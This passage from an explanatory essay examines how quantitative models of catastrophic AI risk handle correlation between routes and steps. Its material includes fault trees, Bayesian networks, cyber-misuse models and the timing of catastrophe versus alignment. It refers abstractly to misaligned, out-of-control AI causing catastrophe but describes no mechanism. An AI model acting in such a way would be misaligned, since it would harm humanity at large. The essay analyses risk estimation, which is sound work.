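Correlation among the five stages could matter more than correlation between the two routes. As discussed earlier, somewhat more pessimistic conditional probabilities would raise the estimate for misalignment from 2.6% to 7.8%. The total would then be 15.2% if the routes are independent and 15.8% if they exclude each other, but still 8% if misalignment caused catastrophe only when misuse would too. The relation between the routes would therefore matter much more than it did at 2.6%, because more likely routes can overlap more.

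### How recent models combine routes

Engineers draw models like these as *fault trees*. The event they want to prevent, such as damage to a reactor core, goes at the top. Below it are the failures that could lead to it, connected by AND gates where all of them are necessary and OR gates where one is enough. A route corresponds to a *minimal cut set*, which *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) defines as the smallest combination of component failures that causes the top-level failure.

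Only the smallest sets of components that cause a disaster count as routes. If A and B are enough, then "A, B and C" is not another route, because C isn't needed. Lists like Dai's, in which some sources of risk are causes or subcategories of others, can easily include such extra routes. Two real routes may also share a component. If the components are independent, routes that share them are associated, so the formula for independent routes gives an upper bound on the total.

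*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) is based on a workshop with 22 experts. Jackson, Raman and colleagues describe the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 reactor safety study as the first large-scale use of fault trees. They think the method needs significant changes before it suits AI, because it assumes that analysts can identify most failures in advance. They also find that work on catastrophic AI risk remains mainly qualitative, and that there are few methods for assigning probabilities to scenarios or comparing them. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to use "state of the art" risk modeling but doesn't define the phrase, and they find no consensus on what such modeling would be.

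Jackson and colleagues discuss using a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of variables in which each has a probability that depends on the variables pointing to it. They note that simpler models in cybersecurity often treat variables as independent or only weakly correlated. A Bayesian network can easily include a common cause. In the two-worlds example, a single variable for the state of the world would point to all the steps. But a network requires many conditional probabilities, and it is difficult to get reliable ones from experts. If five causes each point to the same step and can each be present or absent, a full table for that step needs 32 probabilities.

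In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) propose dividing a danger into representative scenarios and building a separate model for each. In their main application, AI-assisted cyberattacks, each model combines the number of attackers, the number of attempts per year, the chance that every stage of an attack succeeds, and the damage in dollars.

Measuring damage in dollars avoids part of the problem, because expected losses add up whether or not the scenarios are correlated. If two attacks each have a 10% chance of causing $1 billion in damage, the expected total loss is $200 million. Correlation changes only the probability of each possible total. If the attacks are independent, there is a 19% chance of some loss and a 1% chance of losing $2 billion. If they always happen together, both chances are 10%. A regulator therefore still needs the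 correlation to estimate the probability that damage exceeds some limit, which is the kind of claim Murray and colleagues want to support. Anyone estimating existential risk needs it too, because that loss can occur only once.

Correlation also matters within each attack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), the companion paper with the cyber models, assumes that every tactic in an attack is necessary and uses this to justify a form of independence between tactics. Where one tactic requires several techniques, it multiplies their expected chances of success. But necessary steps can still be correlated, for example because a skilled attacker is more likely to succeed with every technique. The paper's models are Bayesian networks that take AI systems' benchmark scores as evidence, so they can capture correlation that comes from the AI's ability. Differences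 in the attackers' skill would need another variable. The paper presents the network as a way to make such assumptions visible so that others can relax them later, which is an advantage over multiplying probabilities alone.

Some purposes require less precision. Murray and colleagues describe another framework, by Wisakanto and colleagues, that sorts likelihoods into bands spanning orders of magnitude. With bands that wide, the difference between 8% and 10.6% for misuse and misalignment together would rarely matter. But correlation within a long chain could still move an estimate by a band or more.

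*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026) has the right structure for a model with several routes but gives no total. It gives each of its four overlapping routes a risk score and combines the scores with a function, Φ, that it leaves undefined. According to the article, defining Φ would require comparable scores and an explicit account of how the routes overlap and depend on each other.

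In the article's notation, three factors appear in all four scores: how capable the AI is, how much access it has to the outside world, and how weak the safeguards are. Uncertainty about any of them would tend to make the routes positively correlated, and the formula for independent routes would then overstate the total probability if each route's probability is held fixed. The article does not multiply all the factors together, because a single zero would make the whole score zero, even though a malicious person, for example, can do harm with a system that has very little autonomy.

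The article separates a civilization-scale catastrophe from humanity's failure to recover from it, so several routes share the same last step. If two independent routes each have a 20% chance of causing such a catastrophe, there is a 36% chance that at least one does. With a single 25% chance that humanity can't recover, the existential risk is 9%. If recovery were instead independent for each route, the risk would be 9.75%, so the shared step again makes little difference.

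The chance of recovering from a catastrophe depends on which catastrophes remain possible. Suppose there is a 10% chance of catastrophe, made up of 8 percentage points from catastrophes humanity would recover from and 2 from those it wouldn't. New safeguards then cut the recoverable part to 2 points and the unrecoverable part to 1.5. The existential risk falls from 2% to 1.5%, but the chance of recovery after a catastrophe also falls, from 80% to 57%. A forecaster who lowers the probability of catastrophe to 3.5% but keeps the 80% chance of recovery, which was based on the old mixture of routes, gets an existential risk of 0.7%, less than half the correct value.

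### The order of events

Chains like Carlsmith's list the steps that must happen but not when they happen. The entrant who surveyed 42 people about his premises wrote a second contest essay about timing. In its model, the outcome is whichever comes first: an out-of-control AI catastrophe, another catastrophe, or a solution to alignment so complete that it removes the danger of AI getting out of control. The entrant kept the probabilities of the steps at their average survey values, drew the time between steps from the survey answers, and ran the simulation thousands of times. The risk of an out-of-control AI catastrophe was 6.7%, compared with 9.8% in the version without timing.

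Part of that difference went to other disasters, such as nuclear war or permanent dictatorship, so not all of it is good news. The rest comes from worlds where AI would eventually have destroyed humanity, but researchers solved alignment first. About a fifth of the respondents expected alignment to come before catastrophe, even though the median dates were 2060 for alignment and 2054 to 2057 for catastrophe. A model that used only the medians would always put alignment a few years after catastrophe.

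The result depends on treating alignment as a single event that ends the risk, which the entrant admits may be wrong. It also depends on how the dates are correlated. Faster AI research, for example, could bring forward both catastrophe and a solution to alignment. Suppose catastrophe is due in either 2050 or 2070 and alignment in either 2055 or 2075, with equal chances. If the dates are independent, alignment comes first a quarter of the time, when catastrophe is late and alignment is early. If the two dates are always either both early or both late, alignment never comes first.

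If catastrophe usually comes slightly before alignment, positive correlation between the dates raises the risk, and drawing the dates separately understates it. If alignment usually came five years before catastrophe, the same correlation would lower the risk. Catastrophe would come first a quarter of the time with independent dates, and never if both dates moved together.
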